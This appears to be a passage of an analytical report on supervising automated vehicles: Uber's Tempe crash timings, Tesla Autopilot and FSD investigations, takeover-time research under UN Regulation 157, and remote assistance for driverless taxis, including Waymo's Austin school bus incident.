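Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² each second. It then held off braking for one second. Uber told the NTSB that it did this because it feared false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently and unnecessarily. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car sounded no alert when the pause began.

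After the pause, Uber's car braked if braking within the limits could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car would therefore brake hard to prevent a collision but not to make one less severe. In Tempe, the pause lasted from 1.2 s to 0.2 s before impact, and the alert sounded when the pause ended.

When the pause began, the car could no longer avoid the crash within Uber's limits, because a car going 43 mph and slowing at 7 m/s² has to start braking about 1.4 s before impact to stop in time. Braking at the full 7 m/s² from the start of the pause would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 18 mph. But Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s². Even without the pause, it would have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. Uber later removed the pause, allowed hard braking to reduce the severity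 of a crash, and let braking build up four times as fast.

### The time margin for two drivers

After the crash, police measured how hard the car could brake on that road and got 0.92 g, or 9 m/s². To stop in time from 43 mph, the car would have had to start braking about 1.1 s before impact.

A driver watching the road would probably have noticed Herzberg about 3.9 s before impact, when the car came out of a bend and she had just stepped into the lane next to the car's. Nothing blocked the view of her even 5.6 s before impact, but drivers in a bend tend not to look far outside their own lane. She appears in the dashboard video only 2 s before impact, but investigators found that the road was much better lit than it looks in the video. A police officer driving the same car at night could see a stand-in pedestrian from 194 m.

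About 6 s before impact, the operator in the driver's seat looked down towards where she had put her phone. She looked up again about 1 s before impact. The table compares her with a driver who was watching the road, and uses a reaction time of 1.5 s for both, which Green found typical for a surprised driver.

| | Driver watching the road | Operator as she was |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First usable sign | 3.9 s before impact | 1.0 s before impact |
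| Last moment to brake | 1.1 s before impact | 1.1 s before impact |
| Time available | 2.8 s | −0.1 s |
| Time required | 1.5 s | 1.5 s |
| Time margin | +1.3 s | −1.6 s |

The NTSB gives the watching driver only 1.9 s, because it subtracts the 2.1 s that the car takes to stop. That is stricter than necessary, since a car braking to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered in that time at its original speed. Even with the agency's figure, the margin is +0.4 s. Few drivers brake as hard as 9 m/s², but the margin is still about +0.9 s at 6.7 m/s², the average for drivers in Savolainen and colleagues' recordings.

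The operator looked up too late. She began to steer about a second afterwards, which is quick for a surprised driver, but that was only 0.02 s before impact. The alert can't have helped, because it sounded less than 0.2 s before she moved the wheel, and even a driver who expects a signal takes about 0.7 s to get a foot to the brake. Nineteen minutes earlier, the software had sounded an alert because it was disengaging, and she took control 3 s later. If she had needed as long in the emergency, the alert would have had to sound about 4 s before impact.

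### What Uber had switched off

The Volvo came with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off automatically whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons. The Volvo radar and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake controller had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems.

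Volvo simulated the crash with its own warning and braking systems on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and angle. The warning came 2.5 s before impact and automatic braking began 1.4 s before. Without any response from the driver, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation favoured the car, since the manufacturer ran it and assumed perfect sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the situation on a track with a dummy and a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it.

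The warning alone might not have been enough, because at 2.5 s it left 1.4 s before the last moment to brake, slightly less than a surprised driver needs. Most of the benefit would have come from the automatic braking.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo which system's braking would take priority. The conflict between the two systems was real, but the engineers solved it within nine months.

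Uber had also removed the second employee who, until autumn 2017, sat in the passenger seat and took notes on the software's behaviour. Giving the note-taking to the driver, who used a tablet, let the company run more cars. A second employee could have spotted hazards, though that was not the main job, and might have discouraged the driver from looking at a phone.

### Why people stop watching

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down, once for 26.5 s straight. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak safety culture and Herzberg's impairment by drugs among the contributing factors.

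The NTSB also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the decline in watchfulness when an automated system seldom fails. Someone who has checked a system a hundred times and found nothing wrong expects to find nothing the next time, so a more reliable system can leave its supervisor less prepared when it does fail. The NTSB cites a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, which found complacency in people supervising several simulated industrial systems at once, and later work that found it in air traffic controllers. In this research, complacency was weaker when the task was simple, and people detected failures less often in systems that rarely failed.

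The Tempe operator had many chances to learn this lesson, having completed the route 73 times with the software driving. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car.

Streaming a show at work can fairly be called misconduct rather than a lapse of attention, but she was not the only operator who broke the rules. Uber seldom reviewed video from the cameras facing its operators, and still identified 18 who had broken its phone rules in under a year. A company that relies on people to watch constantly has to expect such behaviour, whether it counts as complacency or misconduct.

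### Whether driver monitoring is enough

Many engineers and regulators would say that cars should monitor their drivers. After the crash, Uber fitted a camera system that tracks where the operator's eyes point. When the operator looks away from the road for several seconds, the system chimes and sends a report to a supervisor.

The Tempe timings give this view some support. If a chime had sounded 3 s into the operator's last long glance, she would have had about 1.9 s before the last moment to brake, and a margin of about +0.4 s. This assumes she would have found the hazard as soon as she looked up. Chimes earlier in the drive might have had a larger effect, because seven of her glances in the last three minutes lasted at least 3 s. A driver who hears a chime and knows that a supervisor will see the video may well put the phone away long before any emergency.

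Two fatal crashes in 2024 involved Ford Mustang Mach-Es in BlueCruise, a mode that steers and controls speed while the driver, hands off the wheel, must keep watching the road. According to the NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, each car hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away, and that the driver-monitoring system missed glances away from the road.

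Collision Repair Mag, a trade publication, quotes the NTSB's conclusion that Ford's system "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement". In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was probably looking at the car's navigation display. In Philadelphia, the driver was drunk, speeding and probably using a phone. Another driver had swerved round the same stopped cars moments earlier, though the NTSB notes that this driver then lost control and hit a barrier. An attentive driver could therefore have seen the hazard, but perhaps with little time to react.

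In March 2026 the NTSB called for systems that detect distraction better and for federal performance standards for partial automation. Supporters of monitoring can reasonably argue that Ford's version was too weak, and two crashes are not enough to estimate how many others it prevented. But the crashes do show that a monitoring system already on sale can miss the behaviour it is meant to detect, and even a perfect gaze camera would not make a drunk driver respond quickly. Monitoring probably reduces the risk, but there is no good evidence yet that it can keep a person ready, hour after hour, to act within two or three seconds.

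### Hazards in plain view of Tesla drivers

American regulators have examined many more crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but requires constant supervision. In the first fatal crash they investigated, in 2016, the driver should have been able to see a lorry for at least seven seconds, according to NHTSA's reconstruction. A later investigation examined whether this was typical.

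NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 143 crashes in which a Tesla struck something in its path. For 109 of them, the agency had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least 5 s in 59 of these crashes (including 19 where it was visible for 10 s or more), for 2 to 5 s in 42, and for less than 2 s in 8.

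At 30 m/s on a dry road, a surprised driver must see a stationary obstacle while it is still about 3.6 s away to stop in time. In more than half of these crashes, an attentive driver would have had time to spare. Among 135 crashes with usable records of the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had passed Tesla's checks on whether they were paying attention. NHTSA judged those checks weak for a system that drivers could use so freely, and called Tesla an outlier among carmakers. It also criticised Autopilot's steering for switching off when the driver tried to adjust it, because this discouraged drivers from taking part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled all cars with Autopilot to strengthen the system's controls.

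When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it had counted 467 crashes and 14 deaths. These figures don't measure Autopilot's risk per mile, because Tesla did not learn of every crash, and they leave out the times drivers intervened successfully. They are more useful for understanding what went wrong when drivers failed to prevent a crash. Usually, a driver who was watching the road would have had time to react.

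### Late warnings in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also requires a driver to watch the road, but it has raised a different problem that better driver monitoring would not solve. Since mid-2021, Tesla has moved from cameras and radar to cameras alone. Glare, fog or airborne dust can prevent the cameras from detecting a vehicle ahead, so Tesla added software that is supposed to recognize when this happens and warn the driver.

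When a camera image shows no car, that software has the hard task of judging from the image quality whether the road is empty or glare is hiding a car. If it mistakes glare for an empty road, FSD keeps driving as though the road were clear. An attentive driver may take the smooth driving as a sign that the system has detected what they have seen.

NHTSA began investigating in October 2024 and reported its first findings in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In those it reviewed, FSD either did not detect that the cameras were impaired or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. As in Tempe, an alert that late leaves the driver little time to respond. The agency found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in these FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

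Poor visibility affects people too, so an attentive driver might not have avoided all nine crashes. Tesla has since developed an update to the detection software. The company's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. NHTSA also suspects that gaps in Tesla's data led to under-reporting of such crashes.

On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, a more advanced stage of investigation, which Newsday reported could lead to a recall. NHTSA (2026) estimates that the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars. In July the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). It asked for the time between each step, from when something first obscures the view to when the software recognises the problem, alerts the driver and disengages. It also asked why Tesla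 had changed the alert for impaired cameras from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver looking at the road is more likely to miss a silent yellow message than a red one with a sound, though Tesla may have been concerned about false alarms.

The same letter lists public statements that may have led drivers to expect too much of FSD. In one, a user asked about texting while FSD drove, and Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". NHTSA suspects that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the cameras were impaired, or even that they themselves were responsible for stepping in.

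Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, but NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 questions, including those on alerts and the nine crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December the agency had announced neither a recall nor an end to the investigation. Hill and Parkinson (2026) used federal records to report further deaths in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. The published versions of these records are redacted, which limits what outsiders can learn about the role Tesla's systems played.

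## Takeover requests in cars that drive themselves part of the time

The operator in Tempe and the Tesla drivers were supposed to watch the road the whole time. In a car with conditional automation, which engineers call Level 3, the driver may look away while the car steers, brakes and monitors the traffic, until it issues a takeover request, a signal to resume driving. The "time budget" is the time between the request and the moment the car reaches something its software cannot handle, such as a blocked lane or missing lane markings.

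When the limit is an obstacle, the time budget is longer than the time available. Many experiments use a budget of 7 s. If a car is approaching a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s, even firm braking on a dry road can't stop it in time once the last 2.1 s begin, so the time available is 4.9 s. In that time, a driver who was reading has to look up, work out what is wrong, get hands and feet to the controls and choose what to do.

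### The sequence in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving cars that keep their lane without supervision. It applies to roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The first version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h. The version in force since January 2023 allows up to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself when it has to stop.

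| Time after the request | What the car does |
| --- | --- |
| 0 s | Shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and turns off films and other entertainment on its built-in screens |
| 4 s at the latest | Makes the signal stronger and includes vibration |
| Until someone takes over | Keeps driving, and may slow down but normally does not stop |
| 10 s at the earliest | Begins to stop by itself, with its hazard lights on |

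The regulation calls this last step a minimum risk manoeuvre. The car brakes at no more than about 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane. The driver can still take over while it slows. This controlled stop is the car's fallback state, which it enters when nobody responds in time.

The ten-second wait is a minimum. At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 m in that time and needs another 163 m to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the regulation requires a request early enough for the car to stop before the event even if the driver doesn't respond. The request must therefore come at least 524 m ahead at 130 km/h and about 200 m ahead at 60 km/h.

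The car gets less notice of roadworks, bad weather or a load falling off a lorry. It must issue the request as soon as it detects such a problem, but at 130 km/h, roadworks detected 200 m away are only 5.5 s ahead. The car must therefore be able to stop for a blocked lane without the driver's help, at any speed it is allowed to drive.

The regulation does not leave sudden hazards to the driver at all. If avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 m/s² or more, the car must brake by itself, as hard as necessary, or swerve if that is safe. It may even delay giving up control until the danger has passed. When a slower vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid hitting it if the time to collision is greater than

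closing speed / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

provided that the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 s beforehand. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, this comes to 1.2 s. Few drivers who were watching the road could brake in time, and nobody who was reading could.

Severe failures are another exception. If the car loses electrical power, braking or tyre pressure, it may begin to stop at once. The regulation allows for the possibility that a car in this condition will no longer meet the other requirements.

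The car must also check that the driver is available by detecting at least two signs, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 s. If it doesn't detect them, it must sound or show a warning, and issue a takeover request if the driver doesn't respond within 15 s. If a driver falls asleep and every stage takes its full time, the car begins to stop about 55 s after the last sign that the driver was available. At 130 km/h, it travels 2 km in that time. This delay is acceptable only because the car can drive itself in the meantime.

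Newer United Nations rules cover "driver control assistance systems", which may do more of the steering and speed control than older rules allowed. These systems count as Level 2 (partial automation), so the driver remains responsible for watching the road. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, describes the systems approved under Regulation 157 as among the first on sale that let a driver safely hand over control. A driver can therefore be required to watch the road in one car but not in another that feels much the same on a motorway.

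Real cars can also give far less notice than ten seconds. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two cars in situations their steering could not handle. The cars issued takeover requests on average 0.56 s and 0.47 s before leaving the lane, which is less time than an alerted driver needs to move a foot to the brake. Regulation 157 would not permit this, because it requires the car to stay in its lane while it waits for the driver to take over.

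### How quickly drivers take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled results from 129 experiments, nearly all in simulators, with a total of 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the interval from the request, or from the hazard itself if there was no request, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The average was 2.72 s.

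The standard deviation of 1.45 s measures the spread among 520 averages, each from one group of drivers in one set of conditions, not the spread among individual drivers. The averages ranged from 0.69 s to 19.79 s.

Drivers took over much faster when the situation was urgent. Takeover time averaged 2.25 s in groups that had 8 s or less before a collision or were told to respond as fast as possible, compared with 3.95 s in groups that had at least 15 s or faced no foreseeable collision.

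Holding a phone, tablet or other device added 1.33 s to drivers' response time in the experiments that tested its effect directly. A statistical model that allowed for other differences between the experiments gave a smaller increase, from 2.15 s to 2.71 s. The delay seems to come largely from moving the arms from the device to the wheel, which can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld activities wherever a takeover could be urgent. Regulation 157 requires the car to turn off its own screens, but the car cannot remove a phone or newspaper from the driver's hands.

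Drivers took over about 1.4 s sooner when the request included a sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, though only a few experiments compared the two. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), which combines 19 studies, also found that vibration generally worked better than a visual signal, especially when the driver was looking at something else. These findings support the regulation's requirement for more than a light on the dashboard.

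Practice made drivers about 1 s faster on their second takeover than on their first. Most of the experiments tested the same people repeatedly, so an owner who has not had a request for months would probably respond more slowly than the reported averages. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over more slowly when they had other vehicles to consider, but pooled results from 51 studies show faster takeovers in heavy traffic, possibly because it keeps drivers more alert.

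Most research on takeover requests concerns emergencies, but many requests will come before an ordinary motorway exit. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, tested 26 drivers in a simulator with no hazard ahead. The drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the car until it prompted them to resume driving. According to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), they were travelling at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to take control. A car at that speed covers about 800 m in 25.7 s. Drivers reading a newspaper responded more slowly, and their response times varied more.

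### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

The driver who took 25.7 s had no reason to hurry, so the figure does not show how fast that person could have responded. Takeover time depends partly on the time budget. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. A 2024 experiment in its tables tested four time budgets at 60 km/h.

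| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 s | 2.07 s | 0.93 s |
| 7 s | 2.98 s | 4.02 s |
| 11 s | 3.47 s | 7.53 s |
| 15 s | 3.08 s | 11.92 s |

Drivers used some of the extra time but took over with most of it left. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the difference between how fast people can act and how fast they want to. A driver with seconds to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts their seating position before taking the wheel.

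Part of the pattern is an artefact of measurement. If the car reaches an obstacle after 3 s, nobody can record a takeover time of 5 s. The average also excludes drivers who never respond. Short time budgets therefore produce short averages even if some drivers never take over.

Estimates of how much extra warning lengthens takeover time differ widely. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites an increase of 0.2 to 0.3 s for each extra second of warning. The pooled results from 51 studies show an increase of 1.8% per second, or about 0.05 s for a driver who takes 2.7 s to take over. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues list, drivers with 7.5 s of warning were slightly faster than drivers with 4.5 s.

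Either way, the 2.72 s average partly reflects the time budgets that researchers chose. It doesn't show that a 3 s budget is enough for most people, because the drivers in those studies usually had more than 3 s. Similarly, drivers who average 4 s under a generous budget may not need 4 s. To find out how much time drivers need, a designer has to look at how well they drove after taking over.

### Touching the controls and understanding the traffic

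Experimenters disagree about when a takeover is complete. Some measure until the driver's hands return to the wheel or the driver presses a button. Others measure until the first deliberate control input, typically turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way. Liang and colleagues use the later point because the time people take to reach the controls varies little between situations.

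Even a deliberate input shows only that the driver has acted, not how well they are controlling the car. In a 2016 experiment that Visual Expert describes, activities such as reading did not delay the return of drivers' hands to the wheel, but the drivers then controlled the car slightly less well, an effect that timing the return alone would have missed.

Regulation 157 partly recognises this. When a driver takes the wheel in response to a request, the car must also confirm that the driver is attentive before it gives up control. It can check that the driver is looking mainly at the road, or at the mirrors, or has turned their head towards the driving task. But someone can look straight ahead for a second without knowing that a lorry is overtaking or that the car in front has begun to slow. A firm enough turn of the wheel also switches the system off.

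A fast takeover can therefore be worse than a slow one, even though it looks better in a table of takeover times. Suppose a lorry has broken down 300 m ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, and the request comes 10 s before the car would hit it. Braking must begin at least 2.1 s before impact, which leaves the driver 7.9 s to respond. One driver swerves into the next lane after 2 s without checking the mirror and hits an overtaking car. Another spends 5 s looking at the road and the mirrors, then brakes firmly, 2.9 s before the deadline, and stops short of the lorry.

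In pooled results from 51 studies, shorter takeover times were associated with harder braking and steering, less steady lane keeping and a moderate increase in crashes. Taking over quickly may not be the cause, since an urgent situation makes drivers act quickly and also makes a crash more likely. This makes takeover time hard to use as a measure of safety, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a short time may be a sign of danger.

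On real roads, danger often keeps growing after the driver takes control. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, the minimum time to collision was shorter in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before it. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 s after the takeover.

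Many of these drivers probably took over because the gap was already shrinking, and brakes take time to reverse that, so the drivers did not necessarily make things worse. They were also supposed to be watching the road, and in about two thirds of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, they had started to act before the automation disengaged. A driver who has just been reading is unlikely to do better. Wang and Zhou conclude that cars should keep assessing the danger ahead after the handover. Regulation 157 already forbids switching off automatic emergency braking when the driver takes over.

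### What an average hides about the slowest drivers

Takeover times are skewed. Hardly anyone responds in much less than a second, but some people take several times the average. Liang and colleagues list a 2018 experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took an average of 4.33 s to respond to a non-urgent request, with a standard deviation of 1.84 s across individual drivers.

The table applies a lognormal distribution, a common model for skewed times, to those two figures. The last column uses a 2021 experiment in which drivers needed at least 4 s between taking over and reaching the limit to keep collisions to the rate the researchers had set.

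| Time budget | Drivers who have not yet responded | Drivers with less than 4 s left, or none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4.3 s (the average) | 42% | Nearly all |
| 7 s | 8% | 76% |
| 10 s | 1.2% | 16% |
| 15 s | 0.06% | 0.6% |

If these drivers had only the average response time of 4.33 s to take over, 42% would not touch a control in time. Ten seconds would still be too short for about 12,000 drivers in a million takeovers, and about 160,000 would have less than 4 s left to steady the car and deal with whatever lay ahead.

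The real number of very late drivers could be much higher, because the curve describes people who were awake, healthy and taking part in an experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that crashes may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, such as those of a driver who has fallen asleep, so they decline to recommend any time budget as safe. They also found that conditions with longer average times had a wider spread (correlation 0.82), so a distraction that slightly slows the average driver may greatly delay the slowest.

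### Whether ten seconds is enough

Several reviews and experiments support a budget of about ten seconds. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of 17 studies that found it adequate. Liang and colleagues include a 2015 experiment with a 10 s budget in which the slowest driver took 6.7 s. Across the studies they compared, drivers took 2.65 s on average and the budget the experimenters recommended left them another 6.00 s, a total of 8.65 s.

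That total is weaker evidence than it appears, because in eight of the 11 experiments in their table, the researchers recommended the longest budget they had tried or a longer one. Comparing 4 s with 7 s can show that 7 s is better, but not that it is enough. In the 2024 experiment, which tested budgets of up to 15 s, the researchers recommended 15 s. In another study, older people preferred 45 s to 15 s, though more for comfort than safety.

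Eriksson and Stanton object to using emergency data for ordinary handovers. They argue that a lead time of 7 s, which is common in studies of emergencies, could make drivers swerve, change lanes suddenly or brake harshly. Those are acceptable ways to avoid a crash, but they endanger other road users when there is no emergency. Eriksson and Stanton want designers to allow for the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

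Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed budget can suit everyone and propose one that adapts to the driver:

time budget = predicted takeover time + buffer

Researchers have proposed that the car predict the takeover time from the traffic, the driver's posture and where the driver is looking, then add a buffer for errors and for steadying the car. A driver with both hands free and eyes on the road might get 8 s, and one with a laptop 20 s. They think more time is not always better, because drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They hypothesize that the benefit of extra time rises and then falls gently, but this still needs testing.

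The proposal works best for planned events. If a car is due to exit in 3 km, it can easily give a slow driver an extra 20 s. It can't do this for a fallen load, because the time budget then depends on how far ahead the sensors can detect the load. At 130 km/h, a budget of 15 s requires detection at 542 m, and the road may bend or rise within that distance. Slowing down helps a little, since the car takes 13 s to cover 361 m at 100 km/h instead of 10 s at 130 km/h. Otherwise the car must act before the hazard appears, for example by telling the driver to put the laptop away when the sensors cover less of the road ahead.

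The prediction can also be wrong. Liang and colleagues rate eye-tracking cameras as a strong but still emerging way to predict delay, sensitive to poor light and obstructions. A car that wrongly classifies a drowsy driver as ready would allow the least time to take over, even though a drowsy driver needs more. A fixed ten-second period at least does not depend on this prediction.

Other researchers doubt that a driver should serve as the backup. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving* (2017), cites several who consider intermediate automation hazardous because it needs a person who can regain control at any time. The distribution of takeover times supports their view, since some drivers will be asleep, ill or out of the seat however much time the car allows. Experience with Uber's operators and Tesla's drivers suggests that automation complacency will leave others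 unready to respond. On this view, a car should be able to reach a safe state without any response from the driver, and a takeover request should only offer the driver the chance to continue the journey.

This position is stronger where a missed request could lead to a collision, and Regulation 157 already comes close to it. The car must avoid sudden hazards itself, stop for a blocked lane and stop if the driver doesn't respond. If the car does all of this, a driver who needs 12 s to take over causes an unnecessary stop rather than a crash. Ten seconds is then a reasonable wait for most people, and adapting the wait to the driver would mainly prevent unnecessary stops and hurried takeovers.

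The argument depends on how safely the car can stop. On a motorway without a usable hard shoulder, it may come to rest in a traffic lane. A surprised driver approaching at 130 km/h needs about 147 m to stop on a dry road, which may be more than they can see round a bend or over a crest. After a severe failure, the car may also have to stop with damaged brakes or a flat tyre. A driver who took over would have the same brakes and tyres, but could still steer for a gap in the barrier or a lay-by that the software had not recognised.

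## Remote helpers for driverless taxis

A driverless taxi has nobody on board to answer a takeover request, so the ten-second wait in Regulation 157 would achieve nothing. The car must handle emergencies alone. When its software can't interpret a scene, such as an improvised road closure, the car can stop or slow down and send a question to someone in an office, possibly on another continent.

In remote assistance, a person gives the vehicle information or advice but doesn't steer or brake. In remote driving, also called teleoperation, a distant person controls the vehicle over the network. Delay matters much more in remote driving, because the person sees the road as it was a moment ago and each command also arrives late. A helper who only advises can take several seconds to answer a question if the car is stationary or can drive safely in the meantime.

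### What the car does alone

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator, asked seven companies how they use remote staff. Six replied that their helpers can only advise. Tesla also lets its helpers drive at low speed.

Aurora requires its driverless lorries to stay safe even if no helper answers, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). A lorry that gets no reply might, for example, pull off the motorway. In a typical exchange described in Motional's letter to Markey, the car stops and sends the helper a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The helper approves the plan or replaces it with another, such as two lane changes to get round a blocked pick-up area. The car then checks its surroundings again before it moves.

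In 2022, about 90% of Motional's remote interactions involved unusual stationary obstacles. The company says that better software has cut that share to about 6%. Both figures are shares of all interactions, so they don't show whether its cars need less help overall.

At Waymo, helpers' tasks range from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path round an obstacle. Helpers don't watch particular cars. Each request goes to an available helper with the right training. Waymo's letter says the car usually resolves its question before the answer arrives. The company does not intend these requests to help avoid collisions. In one example it gives, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

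Waymo has one tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car stops in a lane of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### How far a car travels before the answer arrives

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published the companies' network delays in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The table adds the distance a car covers during each delay at 15 m/s (54 km/h).

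| Company | One-way latency | Distance at 15 m/s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms, 500 ms at worst | 1.5 to 2.1 m, 7.5 m at worst |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms (median) | 2.3 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | 3.0 m |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms (median) | 3.8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to the helper, 80 ms back | 4.5 m, then 1.2 m |
| Zoox | 333 ms at worst | 5.0 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company compares its own delays to the blink of an eye.

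The network accounts for only a small part of the wait. Waymo says a car gets its answer in "a matter of seconds" on average, including the time the helper takes to look at the scene and respond. Suppose the helper needs 3 s and works in the Philippines, and the question and the reply each take 0.25 s to arrive. In those 3.5 s, a car at 15 m/s travels 52.5 m. With a helper in the United States, it travels 49.5 m. The more distant helper therefore adds 3 m, compared with 15 m for each extra second a helper takes to respond.

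The same car can brake to a stop in 16 m on a dry road, less than a third of the distance it would cover while waiting for a remote helper's response. If there is any danger ahead, it should stop before requesting help.

Markey's office argues that even milliseconds of delay matter when a car in sudden danger needs guidance. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, and points out that nobody has set a similar limit for remote assistance. The concern is justified for remote driving. But if a car needed advice to avoid a collision, eliminating network delay would not prevent the crash, because the car would still travel 45 m in the 3 s the helper takes to read and reply.

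Delay can also make a correct answer out of date. For example, a school bus may switch on its red lights just after the helper has looked at the picture. A longer delay makes this more likely, but even with a fast connection, the car has to check the scene again when the reply arrives.

### How many helpers there are

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of just over 3,000 cars, or one helper for about 43 cars. Roughly half of its helpers work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. Markey's office objects that the overseas staff hold Philippine driving licences and have not passed an American test on the rules of the road. Waymo replies that it trains them on local rules and leaves the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions, to staff in the United States.

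The number of cars per helper is hard to interpret without the number of requests, and all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars need help. Waymo considers the raw count of requests immaterial because its cars resolve most questions themselves. It could exclude those questions by publishing only how often a car acts on a helper's answer. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether 70 helpers have to rush their answers.

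### A wrong answer in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up children on a five-lane street in Austin, Texas. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so drivers in both directions had to stop. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how a vehicle with an automated driving system passed the bus while it was loading students.

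1. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus, in the lane next to the Waymo's.
5. A helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

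There was no crash. The NTSB has not said how long the helper took to answer, but the car was stationary and could have waited until the bus pulled in its stop arms. Waiting would only have delayed an empty taxi briefly.

The car was right to stop at first, and it might have stayed where it was if the helper had not given it the wrong answer. Five human drivers also broke the law at the same bus, so the Waymo did no worse than the traffic around it, although only the Waymo had requested a check from someone else.

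Markey's office asks whether the helper held an American licence or received outdated information over a slow connection. Neither seems likely to explain why the helper answered "No". The helper was in Michigan, the median delay from Waymo's American centres is 150 ms, and the bus had already been displaying its signals while several cars went by. The NTSB has not yet determined the reason for the answer.

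Pressure to answer quickly is another possibility. Waymo measures its helpers by how often they are correct and how long they take. Waymo could have a second helper check any answer that would let a car pass a possible school bus. The check might add several seconds, but a quick answer has little safety value when the car is standing still.

### Whether the car rejects unsafe advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would not follow dangerous advice. Zoox wrote in its letter that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo says its software can reject suggestions and is designed to refuse unsafe paths. Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

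The car can check at least one kind of advice against what its sensors detect. If a helper suggests a path and a cyclist is about to cross it, the car can wait. In Austin, the helper supplied a fact that the car had requested because its own information had not settled the question. The car therefore had less basis for rejecting the answer.

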